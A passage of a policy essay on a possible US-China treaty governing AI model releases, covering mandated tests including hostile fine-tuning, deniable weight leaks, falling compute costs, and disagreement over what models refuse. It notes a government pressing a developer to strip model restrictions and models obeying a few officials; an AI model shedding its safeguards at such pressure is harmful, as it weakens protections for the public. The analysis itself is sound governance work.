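A modest treaty could require each country to run an agreed set of tests, including hostile fine-tuning, before allowing a release, and to publish the scores. Because the released weights would be public, the other country could repeat the tests and would discover within weeks if the first had approved a dangerous model. The model could not be recalled, but both governments would have a reason to test carefully if cheating carried a penalty, such as losing access to the other's market.

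Leaks would be harder to deal with. Everyone can see that a model's weights have appeared online, but not who put them there, so a government could publish a model through an anonymous account and claim it was stolen. The treaty would need rules on how developers guard their weights and some way to check compliance, but both countries would resist letting foreign inspectors into their best laboratories.

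A treaty between two countries would cover nearly all of today's strongest models. That is a large advantage over most arms control, but it would fade. By the slowest estimate, the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²³ in three years, within reach of many more countries and companies.

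The hardest part would be agreeing on what models should refuse to do. The United States and China would both like models that refuse to help terrorists. But a model that protects people's collective control would sometimes have to refuse its own government, and a one-party state has little reason to require that. When Xi spoke of human control, he didn't specify which humans, so AI that obeyed a few officials would satisfy his phrase. The American government has itself recently pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions from a model.

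The two governments are therefore more likely to agree on a threshold for help with pathogens and hacking. A treaty setting that threshold could also keep many obedient models out of ordinary offices, because the models best at dangerous science are often among the best at administrative work. It would not restrict the models each government keeps for itself.
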